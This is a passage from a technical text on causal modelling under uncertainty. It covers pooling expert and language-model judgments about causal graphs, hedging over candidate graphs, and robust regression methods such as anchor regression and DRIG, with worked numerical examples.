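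Another rule is to choose the graph with the fewest total disagreements with the experts. In the famine example, the three experts' own graphs tie for first place. A third rule is to decide on one arrow at a time and reject any that would complete a cycle. The result then depends on the order in which the arrows are considered, so whoever chooses the order can influence it.

An agreed time order is the most useful solution for an uncertainty set. If the experts agree on when things happen and that causes come before their effects, even the lowest voting threshold can't produce a cycle. The developer can then keep every arrow that at least one expert draws, and will miss a real arrow only if nobody on the panel knows about it.

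A majority vote on each arrow can remove an effect that every expert believes in. Bradley and colleagues describe a case where the experts agree that one variable affects another, but each names a different variable in between. No arrow gets a majority, so the combined graph may show no effect.

Averaging the experts' probabilities instead of their graphs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability are independent. One gives each event a probability of 20%, and the other gives each 60%. The averages are 40% for each event and 20% for both together, but independence would require 16%. The averaged probabilities therefore make the events dependent, which neither expert believes. Bradley and colleagues recommend deciding on the arrows before combining the probabilities.

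In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern merge two experts' models only if the models are compatible, which roughly means that for every shared variable, one model contains all of the other's information about that variable's causes. Otherwise they keep the alternatives and give each a probability based on how reliable the experts seem.

### Pooling many people's knowledge

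Lin and colleagues argue that causal knowledge about large systems is too scattered for a small panel to supply. A lung specialist may know how smoking affects disease but nothing about the risks of travel. They cite a study that built a graph with 394 variables from the judgments of roughly 100 people. Asking about every pair of variables once would take 77,421 questions, or about 774 per person.

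Combining several people's answers may cancel out their individual errors. If 21 people each have a 60% chance of being right about an arrow, and their errors are independent, the majority will be correct about 83% of the time. Asking more people won't help if they all learned the same mistake from the same textbook.

A crowd may also include people who are careless or deliberately misleading. Keeping every arrow that anyone draws therefore makes sense for a small panel of trusted experts but not for a crowd, where one participant could fill the graph with arrows. Lin and colleagues propose estimating each person's knowledge, accuracy, confidence and trustworthiness from their answers, and weighting the answers accordingly. Their paper sets out a research programme. It includes a study of 20 people that shows how much participants differ, but it does not show that pooling their answers recovers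 the right graph.

### Language models as experts

A language model can answer questions about thousands of pairs of variables using only their names. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery* (Tench and Demeester, 2026) cites earlier research in which language models were quite good at judging which of two variables causes the other, but could struggle to tell causation from correlation. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which models often produced invalid graphs, gave different answers when a question was reworded, and did worse on complex problems and in unfamiliar domains.

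Vashishtha and colleagues found that asking a language model about one pair of variables at a time led to many cycles. They got fewer cycles by asking about three variables together and telling the model to avoid cycles among them. With d variables, each pair appears in d − 2 of these triplets, so the model answers the same question several times, and a vote decides the final answer. With this method, two small models, Phi-3 and Llama-3 8B, gave more accurate causal orders than GPT-4 did when asked about pairs. The method also helped human annotators. The repeated answers from one model aren't independent, though, so a vote can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

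Hiremath and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 on 11 proteins from the cell-signalling data described in the previous section. A discovery algorithm guided by Claude's guesses produced a better graph than either Claude or the data-driven methods did alone. But researchers published a graph of these proteins in 2005, so Claude may have remembered it instead of working out the causal relationships. Memory is useful when a system is well studied, but this result is weak evidence of how well a model would do on variables that no published graph covers.

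These language models are all now well behind the best ones, so newer models may make fewer mistakes. But no model can have learned a hospital's unpublished ordering policy from its training data. Language models are therefore likely to help more with the first two questions, which are often about general medical knowledge, than with the question of which local mechanisms will change and by how much.

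### Why hard constraints are risky

The simplest way to use advice is as a hard constraint, which forces an algorithm to include or exclude certain arrows. Hiremath and colleagues show that this can go badly wrong. In a medical version of their example, flu causes fever, coughing and fatigue, and nothing else connects the three symptoms. An expert wrongly insists that flu is unrelated to all three.

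PC would normally find that the symptoms are independent given flu and remove the lines between them. But it only conditions on variables that are still connected to the pair it is testing, and the constraint has disconnected flu, so it never runs the necessary tests. Even with unlimited data, its graph contains three false lines between the symptoms and none of the real ones. A developer who marked the prevalence of flu as mutable would conclude from this graph that an epidemic has no effect on how many people have a fever.

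Soft constraints only tilt the result towards the expert's view, but they cause problems too. One method shifts the test statistic to reflect the expert's opinion. In a standard test at the 5% level with one degree of freedom, a shift of 2 in favour of an arrow raises the false-positive rate to about 17%, however large the sample.

Other methods add a term for the expert's opinion to the score that measures how well a graph fits. Hiremath and colleagues object that the two terms aren't on the same scale, so one may outweigh the other. This mismatch matters most in small samples. If the expert's term stays fixed and doesn't rule out any graph completely, enough data will outweigh it.

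### Using guesses only to order the tests

Guess2Graph, the method that Hiremath and colleagues propose, lets the expert influence the order of the tests but not their results. It works as follows:

1. Ask the expert to guess the graph.
2. Divide the lines between variables into those the expert thinks are wrong and those the expert thinks are real.
3. Test the supposedly wrong lines first, and remove a line only if a test finds independence.

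The order matters because any test can be wrong. If one end of a line has three other neighbours, PC may test the line eight times, once for each subset of those neighbours. Removing one wrong neighbour beforehand cuts this to four tests. If every test had an independent 10% chance of missing a real dependence, a real line would survive eight tests 43% of the time and four tests 66% of the time.

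Hiremath and colleagues develop two versions. PC-Guess keeps PC's usual rounds, so a wrong line that can only be removed by conditioning on two variables remains until the third round, whatever the expert says. gPC-Guess finishes all the tests on one line before moving to the next, so it can act on the expert's advice immediately.

With unlimited data, both versions find the same graph as PC even if every guess is wrong. With limited data, gPC-Guess is at least as likely to find all the right lines as the same algorithm with a random test order, if the expert is right about each line at least half the time. The proof assumes that the expert's errors are independent and equally common for real and wrong lines. Experts who mistake indirect effects for direct ones violate this assumption, because they accept too many lines.

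In simulations with 20 variables and 100 cases, gPC-Guess beat the other methods once the expert judged 70% of the lines correctly. On the protein data, its F1 score rose by more than 30 percentage points as the accuracy of a simulated expert improved. Claude's guesses raised the score by 15%. An expert who was wrong more often than right lowered it by about 8%.

The guarantee assumes that PC would find the right graph with enough data, which isn't always true. In the laboratory example, the zeros recorded for untested patients make PC remove the line between disease and test order. Guess2Graph would remove it too, even if every doctor said that the disease affects testing. Here the developer should trust the doctors and add the arrow afterwards, which is safe because it follows the causal order.

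### Deferring to experts when algorithms disagree

Research on learning to defer studies when an automated system should leave a decision to a human. Tench and Demeester apply this idea to causal graphs, but use fixed rules instead of learned ones to decide when to ask an expert. They run eight discovery algorithms and count how many find a line between each pair of variables. A line found by a majority goes into the graph. If fewer find it, but still more than a chosen minimum, the expert can reject it. The expert also decides a line's direction when the algorithms don't agree on it clearly enough. After a set number of questions, the majority of algorithms decides the remaining cases.

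They tested this with a simulated expert who gave correct answers at a fixed rate, so the results don't show how well a real doctor or language model would do. On data without added errors, the method found significantly more of the true arrows than PC in all 26 settings, but the share of its arrows that were correct was significantly higher in only one. This tradeoff is reasonable for an uncertainty set.

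### Asking for an order instead of arrows

Vashishtha and colleagues argue that developers should ask experts for a causal order, a list in which every cause comes before its effects. Suppose the true graph is the chain A → B → C → D. An expert who knows the graph perfectly but is asked about only two variables at a time will also correctly say that A affects C and D and that B affects D. If the developer draws an arrow for each answer, the graph has six arrows instead of three, but it still gives the right order. Vashishtha and colleagues prove that this holds for any graph and any expert who makes no mistakes.

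If there are no hidden common causes, the causal order is enough to build a valid uncertainty set, so the developer only has to ask which mechanisms may change and by how much. In the laboratory example, the order is disease, then test order, then result, and drawing every arrow it allows gives the right graph. In larger graphs, this usually gives too many arrows, and the developer can remove some if there is good evidence against them.

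Asking for an order lets the expert concentrate on the answers where a mistake matters most, but the expert can still get the order wrong. This reverses an arrow, which is the most serious risk because it can void the guarantee. If two experts disagree about which of two variables comes first, the developer has to work with more than one graph, because drawing both arrows would create a cycle.

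## Hedging over several candidate graphs

A developer who can't settle on one graph can prepare for several at once. Each candidate graph G, with its mutable mechanisms marked, gives an uncertainty set U_G. The union of these sets contains every distribution that belongs to at least one of them, and a model's worst-case risk over the union is the highest of its worst-case risks over the separate sets:

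sup_{Q ∈ ∪U_G} E_Q[ loss ] = max_G sup_{Q ∈ U_G} E_Q[ loss ]

To evaluate a finished model, the developer can therefore apply the earlier methods to each graph and take the highest result. The guarantee holds if at least one candidate graph is correct, along with its marks and limits, even if the developer doesn't know which one.

If the candidate graphs agree on the causal order and fit the training data, a single graph with all their arrows also covers the union of their uncertainty sets, but its own set may be larger. Suppose one expert says that doctors order tests based on age and another says they order them based on disease. The combined graph also covers hospitals where doctors consider both. If the candidates disagree about the direction of an arrow, the union is needed instead.

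### What hedging costs

In the earlier two-variable example, X equals Y in 80% of training cases and the mechanism of X may change freely. Predicting Y = X has a worst-case error of 0.2 if X causes Y and 1 if Y causes X. Over the union of the two graphs' uncertainty sets, the lowest possible worst-case error is 0.5, which a coin toss achieves.

Now suppose that, if Y causes X, each rate P(X = 1 | Y) can move by at most 0.2. In the worst case, the rate for Y = 1 falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the rate for Y = 0 rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so the rule Y = X is wrong in 40% of cases. If X causes Y, the rule's error stays at 0.2 however P(X) changes, so its error over the union is at most 0.4. No other rule has a lower worst-case error, because Y = X is the best rule when the rates are 0.6 and 0.4.

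| Limit on each rate if Y causes X | Best guarantee if X causes Y | Best guarantee if Y causes X | Best guarantee over the union | Rule that achieves it over the union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Y = X |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Y = X |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Y = X or a coin toss |
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A coin toss |

With a limit of 0.2 on how far a mechanism can move, Y = X is the best rule under either graph. The developer therefore keeps the same model, with the same 20% error in environments like the training one, and hedging only weakens the guarantee. Without a limit, hedging replaces the model with random guessing, which is wrong half the time in every environment.

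Each candidate graph needs its own limits because the limits apply to mechanisms, and the graphs disagree about what those are. For example, P(X | Y) is a mechanism if Y causes X, but not if X causes Y. Suppose X causes Y, and the share of cases with X = 1 rises from 50% to 80% while P(Y | X) stays the same. P(X = 1 | Y = 0) could then rise from 20% to 50%, so a limit of 0.2 on changes in that rate would wrongly exclude this environment.

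A third candidate graph, in which a hidden common cause produces the whole association between X and Y, adds no distributions to hedge against. The hidden cause could be an exact copy of Y, so X could depend on it in any way that X could depend on Y. The uncertainty set is therefore the same as when Y causes X.

### How many graphs to check

Ten variables allow far too many graphs to check one by one, but most of their differences don't affect the uncertainty set. If there are no hidden common causes, the reweighting formula uses only the mutable variables and their parents. So two graphs that fit the training data and give each mutable variable the same parents have the same uncertainty set, even if they differ elsewhere.

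If only one of the ten variables is mutable, it has at most 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of parents. If experts are unsure about only three possible parents, eight sets remain. It therefore makes sense to ask experts about the causes of the mutable variables first.

### Testing a candidate graph

The developer can also compare each candidate with the data:

1. List the pairs of variables with no arrow between them.
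2. For each pair, use d-separation to find a set of variables that blocks every path. If there are no hidden common causes, the parents of whichever variable comes later in the causal order will do.
3. Test whether the two variables are independent given that set.
4. If they are clearly dependent, add an arrow or reject the graph.

For example, the chain age → treatment → recovery implies that age and recovery are independent among patients with the same treatment. If 70% of young treated patients in a large sample recover but only 50% of old ones do, the graph is wrong. Age may affect recovery directly, or treatment and recovery may have a hidden common cause.

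A correct graph can fail a statistical test by chance. If it implies 20 independences and the developer tests each at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64% when the tests are independent. Adding an unnecessary arrow that follows the causal order is safe, but rejecting the graph could remove the only correct candidate from the union and void the guarantee. Rejecting a graph should therefore require stronger evidence than adding an arrow.

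Passing proves much less than failing. The laboratory graph implies no independences, so it can't fail. The five other graphs with an arrow between every pair of the three variables can't fail either, and in some of them the test result causes the disease. A graph that implies independences may pass because the sample is too small to detect a weak effect.

Even with unlimited data, a wrong graph can pass every check against the data. In the laboratory example, the zeros recorded for untested patients hide the arrow from disease to test order, so a graph that omits this arrow can pass. Data from a second hospital with a different ordering policy would expose the mistake, because the share of sick patients among the untested would differ.

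### One predictor for a whole class of graphs

When mutable mechanisms may change without limit, the developer can look for a single predictor that is stable under every candidate. I-SPEC, a method from two of the three developers of the surgery estimator, does this without a complete graph:

1. The developer declares which mechanisms may change.
2. An algorithm uses data to learn a partial ancestral graph, the kind that FCI returns, which represents a whole equivalence class.
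3. I-SPEC searches for an interventional distribution that is stable under the declared changes and that the partial graph is enough to identify. The same formula must therefore be correct for every member of the class.
4. The developer fits a model to that distribution.

The search also covers stable subsets of features, which often give less accurate predictions. When applied to patient mortality, the method produced a model that was robust to the declared shifts, without requiring the full graph to be drawn first.

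The earlier example with smoking, asbestos, lung disease and coughing shows when this can work. FCI finds that lung disease causes coughing, with no hidden common cause, but leaves open whether smoking causes lung disease or only shares a hidden cause with it. If the developer wants to predict coughing and the mechanism of lung disease may change, the uncertainty about smoking doesn't matter, because P(coughing | lung disease) is stable under every graph in the class.

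Now suppose the developer wants to predict lung disease from smoking and asbestos exposure, and smoking habits may change. The model should use smoking if it causes the disease, but leave it out if a hidden cause produces the association, because a change in smoking habits can then make smoking misleading. Neither model is stable in both cases, so no formula works for the whole class. The developer can still assume limits on how much smoking habits change and compute the worst case over the union.

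I-SPEC depends on the independence tests behind the partial graph, so covering a whole equivalence class offers no protection if those tests produce a class that omits the correct graph. In the original laboratory example, the blank entries lead FCI to the same kind of error as PC, and P(disease | L) appears stable under every graph in the class when the ordering policy changes. But P(disease | L) is the ordinary model the example began with, and its worst-case error is 84% because L = 0 still reveals that a doctor didn't order the test.

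### Bounds over all plausible graphs

*Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer choose the candidate graphs more flexibly. The developer lists the arrows that certainly exist and those that certainly don't, and leaves the rest open. The method then looks for the smallest and largest causal effects implied by the compatible graphs without cycles.

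Suppose exercise and sleep both improve a health score, and each raises it by 1 point per unit when the other stays the same. Exercise and sleep each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, but nobody knows which affects the other. If sleep affects exercise, an extra unit of exercise raises the score by 1. If exercise affects sleep, the extra unit also adds half a unit of sleep, so the score rises by 1.5. The bounds on the total effect of exercise across the two graphs are therefore 1 and 1.5.

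With many uncertain arrows, checking every graph takes too long. Padh and colleagues search as follows:

1. Give each uncertain arrow an adjustable probability, and fix the certain ones.
2. Draw a graph from these probabilities, work out which variables to adjust for, and estimate the effect with a regression.
3. Change the probabilities in the direction that raises the estimate, or lowers it for the lower bound.
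4. Repeat, with a penalty for cycles like the constraint in NOTEARS.

Another version draws a causal order first and allows only arrows that follow it. This rules out cycles, but the method can't force an arrow to exist, so it treats even arrows known to exist as uncertain. The bounds remain valid but may be wider.

In simulations with randomly chosen uncertain arrows, the penalty version's bounds contained the true effect in 97% of linear cases and 99% of nonlinear ones. On average, they were more than twice as wide as the exact bounds, partly because Padh and colleagues widened them to allow for sampling error. The search can stop before it reaches the true extremes, so the method doesn't guarantee valid bounds.

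For a test, they combined simulated outcomes with the real characteristics of 747 children from a trial of home visits for babies with low birth weight. They ran PC on ten orderings of the variables, treated arrows that appeared in every result as certain, and ruled out arrows that never appeared. The bounds on the effect of the visits were 2.4 and 7.2, and the true effect was 4.7. The lower bound had a standard deviation of 2.0 across resamples of the data, so the value of 2.4 is weak evidence that the effect is positive under every candidate graph. Ten runs on the same data can also share a mistake, as they would in the laboratory example.

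Bounding a predictor's risk takes another step. When every variable is recorded, each graph implies a single value for a causal effect, but a predictor's risk also depends on which shift occurs. The developer has to solve

max_G max_{Q ∈ U_G} E_Q[ loss ]

The outer maximum is a search over graphs, like the one above. The inner maximum requires marks and limits for every graph, and a method for finding the worst shift. If all variables are recorded, the reweighting or quadratic methods of Thams and colleagues can find that shift. Neural-TR, by Jalaldoust and colleagues, also allows hidden common causes, but it takes a single selection diagram as given.

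If the list of graphs is short, the developer can run the inner search on each one, but with a long list the outer search would have to retrain Neural-TR's networks at every step. The outer search would also have to consider hidden common causes, which Padh and colleagues assume are absent. Stopping either search too early would make the predictor look safer than it is.

### Averaging over graphs

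A union gives an unlikely graph as much influence as a likely one. Bayesian methods instead weight each graph by its probability given the data. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) argues for this approach on the grounds that methods that commit to a single graph tend to be overconfident.

Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, studies when averaging pays. In his main example, people who take part in a job training programme are more likely to find work. Training may help them, or people with better prospects may be more likely to sign up. An agency that picks the likelier graph acts as if it were certain. Averaging means choosing the action a with the lowest expected loss over both graphs:

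min_a Σ_G P(G | data) · E[ loss(a, G) | data ]

Suppose the agency assigns 60% probability to the graph where training helps. The effect is 2 if training helps and 0 if it doesn't. The loss is ½(effect − a)², where a is the size of the expansion.

| Approach | Action | Loss if training helps | Loss if it doesn't | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the likelier graph | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 |
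| Average over both graphs | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Minimise the worst case | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Averaging over the graphs has the lowest expected loss, but its loss can reach 0.72. Minimising the worst case keeps the loss at 0.50 under either graph. Kaptein finds that averaging helps most when the graph is quite uncertain, the best action differs between the candidates, and the loss is sensitive to the choice. In 6,400 simulations, averaging had a lower mean loss than picking the more likely graph, and the advantage was largest in small samples.

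The optimality proof assumes that the developer's initial probabilities match how often each graph actually occurs. If the probabilities are badly calibrated, picking one graph can work better. Kaptein also describes how averaging the actions can fail when the loss is large unless the action exceeds a threshold. If the best actions under the two graphs are opposite, their average is near zero, and the loss is large under both graphs. Choosing the action with the lowest average loss, as in the formula above, avoids this problem if another action does better than zero.

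Obtaining the probabilities is the harder problem. Kaptein resampled the data 100 times and counted how often a discovery method selected each direction, which only approximates a Bayesian probability. The simulated data had nonlinear effects or uneven noise, which can reveal the direction. No discovery method works well when the cause is binary. In the two-variable example, both graphs fit the data equally well, so with the usual priors, a developer who starts with a 60% probability for X → Y will stay at 60% no matter how much data they collect.

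Averaging worst-case errors over the candidate graphs does not give a worst-case guarantee, because the error under one graph can exceed the average. Suppose the developer gives X → Y a probability of 90% and Y → X the other 10%, and allows free changes to X. The rule Y = X has a worst-case error of 0.2 under X → Y and 1 under Y → X, where it can be wrong every time. The average is 0.28, which beats the coin toss, as it would whenever the probability of X → Y is above 62.5%.

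### Averaging for image classification

*CGU-BAYES* (2026) applies averaging to images from unfamiliar environments:

1. A neural network turns each image into a few dozen features.
2. A Bayesian discovery method draws about ten graphs that connect the features with the label.
3. For each graph, a classifier uses only the label's Markov blanket, meaning its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects.
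4. For each new image, the method averages the classifiers' predictions and gives less weight to classifiers that are less certain about the features they use.

The weight is proportional to exp(−αu), where u measures this uncertainty and α sets how strongly it affects the weight. A classifier can be certain and wrong, so these weights don't directly measure which graph is correct.

The researchers tested the method on a version of the coloured-digit task. Colour matched the label in 80% and 90% of images in the two training environments, but in only 10% of test images. In one configuration, test accuracy was 70.5% with the uncertainty weights and 55.8% without them. The choice of discovery method mattered even more. In another configuration, accuracy was 74.1% with the best method and 21.7% with the worst. The lower figure is far below chance, which suggests that the classifiers still relied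 on colour.

On three collections of photographs and drawings, the basic version of *CGU-BAYES* had average accuracies of 82.5%, 89.0% and 69.5%. A similar method that uses only one set of features had 82.3%, 89.1% and 67.0%, so averaging over several sets clearly helped on only one of the three collections.

The method also assumes that the environment is not in the label's Markov blanket. This means there can be no feature that both the label and the environment directly affect, such as the test order in the laboratory example. Averaging over more graphs doesn't remove this limitation if they all share the assumption.

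### Combining probabilities with a union

A developer who trusts the probabilities can use them to shorten the list of candidates. The developer adds graphs to the list, most likely first, until their probabilities total at least, say, 95%, and computes the worst-case loss over the union of their uncertainty sets. If the probabilities are right, the correct graph is missing from the list at most 5% of the time.

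In the two-variable example, a developer who is 60% confident in X → Y has to keep both graphs, so the best guarantee is 0.5 if the rates can change freely, or 0.4 if they can move by at most 0.2. A developer who is 97% confident can drop Y → X and state a guarantee of 0.2, with a 3% chance that it is void. That 97% confidence would have to come from outside knowledge, not from the data.

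## Using differences between training environments instead of a graph

All the methods so far start from at least one causal graph. A developer with data from several environments can build an uncertainty set without a graph, by measuring how those environments differ and assuming that new environments will differ in the same ways, perhaps more strongly. For example, if training regions differ in average salt intake, the set can include regions where the difference is several times larger. The causal structure still determines how a change in salt intake affects other variables, but the developer doesn't have to know that structure.

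### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, develop this idea for linear models. An anchor A is a recorded variable, such as region or season, that makes the data vary but that nothing else in the system affects. If W lists the features X, the outcome Y and any hidden variables, the model is

W = BW + MA + ε

The matrix B holds the effects of these variables on one another, M holds the effects of the anchor A, and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of A. The developer knows neither matrix. A new environment replaces MA with some other shift δ, also independent of ε.

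For any coefficients b, the prediction error r = Y − bᵀX is a linear function of W, and W is a linear function of the noise and the shift. So r = uᵀ(ε + δ) for some vector u that depends on b, and the risk is

E[r²] = E[(uᵀε)²] + E[(uᵀδ)²]

Suppose the mean squared shift in every direction is at most γ times what it was in training. The highest possible risk is then E[(uᵀε)²] + γ · E[(uᵀMA)²]. The developer can estimate both terms, because uᵀMA is the part of the training error that the anchor predicts and uᵀε is the rest. If P_A r is the best linear prediction of r from A, anchor regression therefore solves

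min_b E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ · E[(P_A r)²]

When the anchor is an environment label, P_A r is the average error in each environment. The formula leaves out differences between environments when γ = 0, is ordinary regression when γ = 1, and approaches instrumental-variable regression as γ grows.

The computation only requires an ordinary regression on rescaled data. After centring the data, one multiplies each environment's averages of X and Y by √γ and leaves each case's difference from those averages unchanged. With γ = 4, this is equivalent to training on data in which the environments' averages are twice as far apart as they really are.

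### The strength parameter in an example

In the earlier salt example, salt intake X raises blood pressure Y, and unrecorded stress H affects both. Now add two equally large regions, with A = 1 where food is saltier and A = −1 where it is less salty:

X = A + H + N

Y = X + H

H and N are independent with variance 1. For a coefficient b, the objective is (2 − b)² + (1 − b)² + γ(1 − b)², and its minimum is at b = 1 + 1/(2 + γ). The table gives the mean squared error in new regions whose average salt intake lies 1, 2, 3 or 5 units from the overall training average:

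| γ | Coefficient on salt | 1 unit (as in training) | 2 units | 3 units | 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 6.75 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.42 |
| 9 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Setting γ = 4 protects against regions up to 2 units from the average, with a worst-case error of 0.83, but it raises the error in regions like the training ones from 0.67 to 0.75. The causal coefficient (last row) has the same error everywhere, but it does better than γ = 4 only when the shift exceeds 3 units.

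Anchor regression reaches the causal coefficient in this example because region affects blood pressure only through salt. The guarantee from Rothenhäusler and colleagues also holds when the anchor affects the outcome or the hidden variables directly. Suppose the saltier region also has a climate that raises blood pressure by 1 unit, and the other region has the opposite climate. As γ grows, the coefficient approaches 2 instead of 1. With a coefficient of 2, the error is 1 in any region where salt and climate keep the same ratio, however extreme they are. But the error is 26 in a region that is 5 units saltier and has an average climate. The guarantee covers only changes in which salt and climate move together as they did in the training data.

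### Using changes in spread

Environments can also differ in how much a variable varies. Suppose two regions have the same average salt intake, but diets in the second are more diverse, which adds 2 to the variance of X. Anchor regression can't use this difference, because it compares environments only by their averages. Its coefficient stays at 1.33 whatever the value of γ.

DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients), the method of Shen and colleagues, uses both kinds of difference. One environment, numbered 0, serves as a reference. If R_e(b) is the risk in environment e and the weights w_e add up to 1, DRIG solves

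min_b R_0(b) + γ · Σ_e w_e · ( R_e(b) − R_0(b) )

This equals ordinary regression on the reference environment when γ = 0 and on the pooled data when γ = 1. For larger γ, it gives more weight to the extra risk in the other environments than pooling does. In the example with diverse diets, DRIG's coefficient is again 1 + 1/(2 + γ), so the table's rows also apply to it. With γ = 4, its error is 1.42 in a region 5 units from the average, compared with 3.33 for anchor regression.

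DRIG's uncertainty set follows from the same argument as before. Let S_e be the average of εεᵀ in environment e, which captures both the means and the spread of the noise, and let v be the noise in a new environment. The set contains every environment with

E[vvᵀ] ≼ S_0 + γ · Σ_e w_e · (S_e − S_0)

where ≼ means that the left side is no larger than the right in any direction. Shen and colleagues prove that the highest risk over this set is exactly the DRIG objective. They also show that the set contains the one for anchor regression, and that the two methods coincide when environments differ only in their means. With two environments, anchor regression can extend its protection in at most two directions, however many variables there are. DRIG can extend it in every direction if all the variables vary more in the second environment.

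Group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the highest risk over the training environments, has no equivalent of γ. If one training environment has the most noise in every direction, the method protects only against noise up to that level.

The developer still has to choose γ, much as they would choose the radius of a distance ball. Early data from the new environment can help. Shen and colleagues give the example of predicting patients' heart rates 48 hours after they enter intensive care. A new hospital soon has data on many patients' features but few of their outcomes. The developer can choose γ and the weights so that the edge of the set matches the averages and spread of those features.

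### The assumptions that remain

Neither method needs a graph, and both allow hidden common causes, but their guarantees rest on a structural model all the same:

- **Linear effects:** each variable is a linear function of its causes plus noise, and the developer measures squared error.
- **Fixed effects:** the effects of the variables on one another, B, are the same in every environment, including new ones.
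- **Outside environments:** nothing in the system affects which environment a case comes from.
- **A quiet reference environment (DRIG only):** the noise in environment 0 is no larger in any direction than in the others. The developer can check this from the averages of the products of the recorded variables. Shen and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker condition.

The third assumption fails if, for example, doctors refer patients with high blood pressure to a specialist hospital, because the outcome then partly determines the hospital label.

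The second assumption excludes many of the shifts in earlier sections. The salt example originally included a country where stressed people eat less salt instead of more. There, the model with γ = 4 has an error of 1.39, although its supposed worst case is 0.83. Raising γ doesn't bring that country into the set, because the guaranteed error stays below 1 for every finite γ while the actual error stays above 1. The laboratory example doesn't fit either, because a new ordering policy changes how strongly the disease affects testing, and the test order is a yes-or-no variable. A graph with a mutable mechanism covers such changes, and losing that coverage is the main drawback of relying on differences between environments.

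### Shifts in unseen directions

Even if all the assumptions hold, a new environment may differ from the old ones in a way that no two training environments did. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) work out what a developer can still guarantee. They consider shifts that affect the features directly and the outcome only through them:

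X = shift + η

Y = βᵀX + ξ

The noise terms η and ξ may be correlated because of hidden common causes. Suppose the features are salt and alcohol, and the training regions differ only in salt. We can then learn the causal coefficient on salt by comparing the regions, but not the one on alcohol, because alcohol's association with blood pressure could come from the alcohol itself or from a hidden cause such as stress. The robust risk is therefore only partly identified, meaning that several values are consistent with the training data. As in partial transportability, we take the highest of these values.

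That highest value can be infinite unless the developer limits how large the causal effects may be. Kostin and colleagues assume that the length of β is at most C. The worst-case robust risk of a model with coefficients b is then

R_0(b) + γ · (β_S − b)ᵀ M (β_S − b) + γ′ · (C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)²

The terms have the following meanings:

- R_0(b) is the risk in the reference environment.
- The second term is the penalty for shifts in seen directions, as in anchor regression. β_S is the part of β that the data determine, M describes the seen shifts, and γ is their strength.
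- The third term is the penalty for unseen directions, which form the columns of R, and γ′ is the strength of the shifts along them. C_ker = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²) is the largest possible size of the part of β that the data leave open.

The third term adds the two sizes because the true effect may have the opposite sign from the model's coefficient. Suppose the causal coefficient on alcohol lies between −1 and 1, and ordinary regression gives 0.6. In a region where people drink 2 units more, γ′ is 4, and the penalty is 4 × (0.6 + 1)² ≈ 10.2, compared with 4 for a model that ignores alcohol.

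If alcohol has variance 1 and is unrelated to salt, ignoring it raises the risk in the reference environment by 0.36, but is still the best choice if γ′ is at least 0.6. For γ′ = 0.2, the best coefficient is 0.33, so the best model uses alcohol only partly. Kostin and colleagues prove more generally that the best model ignores the unseen directions once the possible shifts along them are large enough. Even this model's worst-case risk keeps growing with γ′, whereas along seen directions the best achievable risk levels off as shifts get stronger.

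### How the ranking of methods changes

Anchor regression is the best method in this setting when new environments shift only in directions seen in training. When the shifts are in entirely new directions, its worst-case risk grows at the same rate as that of ordinary regression. Kostin and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations with 15 features, where training environments differed in six directions. For shifts in those six directions, anchor regression's error levelled off while ordinary regression's kept rising. When they added shifts in two new directions, both methods' errors rose much faster than that of the model that minimises the worst-case robust risk.

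They then used measurements of gene activity in 162,751 human cells. The task was to predict the activity of one gene from the three genes most strongly related to it, and they repeated it for 28 target genes. Each model learned from 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells in which researchers had suppressed one of the three predictor genes. The test cells came from the same kind of experiment, from experiments that suppressed one of the other two genes, or from a mixture:

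| Share of test cells with an unseen shift | Result, averaged over 84 training sets |
|---|---|
| 0% | Anchor regression and DRIG do best |
| 33%, 67% and 100% | Anchor regression and DRIG do worse than ordinary regression, and the lead of the worst-case robust model over them grows with the share |

The worst-case robust model's error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts grew stronger, while the errors of the other robust methods rose considerably.

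So a modest share of unseen shifts was enough to make two robust methods perform worse than no protection. The comparison favours the new method, since it was the only one designed for unseen directions and two of the three possible directions were unseen. Anchor regression and DRIG also used a high strength, γ = 50, which would reduce their accuracy if a gene other than the seen one changed. But a developer who expects shifts only in seen directions could easily choose the same strength.

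### Synthetic environments from a single dataset

Many developers have data from only one environment. Yang and colleagues, in their paper of October 2026, create artificial environments from such data by giving some cases more weight than others. They assume that

Y = g₀(X) + ε

where g₀ is the causal function and the noise ε is independent of g₀(X). If the outcome follows this model, the causal function's mean squared error is the same for cases with low predictions as for cases with high ones. A model that relies on a consequence of the outcome will often be more accurate at some predicted values than at others. The method uses this difference as follows:

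1. Take a candidate model g and sort the cases by its predictions.
2. For each threshold s, form a synthetic environment from the cases with predictions up to s.
3. Compare the mean squared error in each synthetic environment with the overall error.
4. Combine the squared differences, giving less weight to small synthetic environments, into a penalty T(g) that is zero only if the error is the same in all of them.
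5. Choose the model that minimises the overall error plus λ · T(g).

For a finite λ, the result protects against changes in how common different predicted values are. This is a kind of covariate shift, so the guarantee does not cover environments where P(Y | X) changes.

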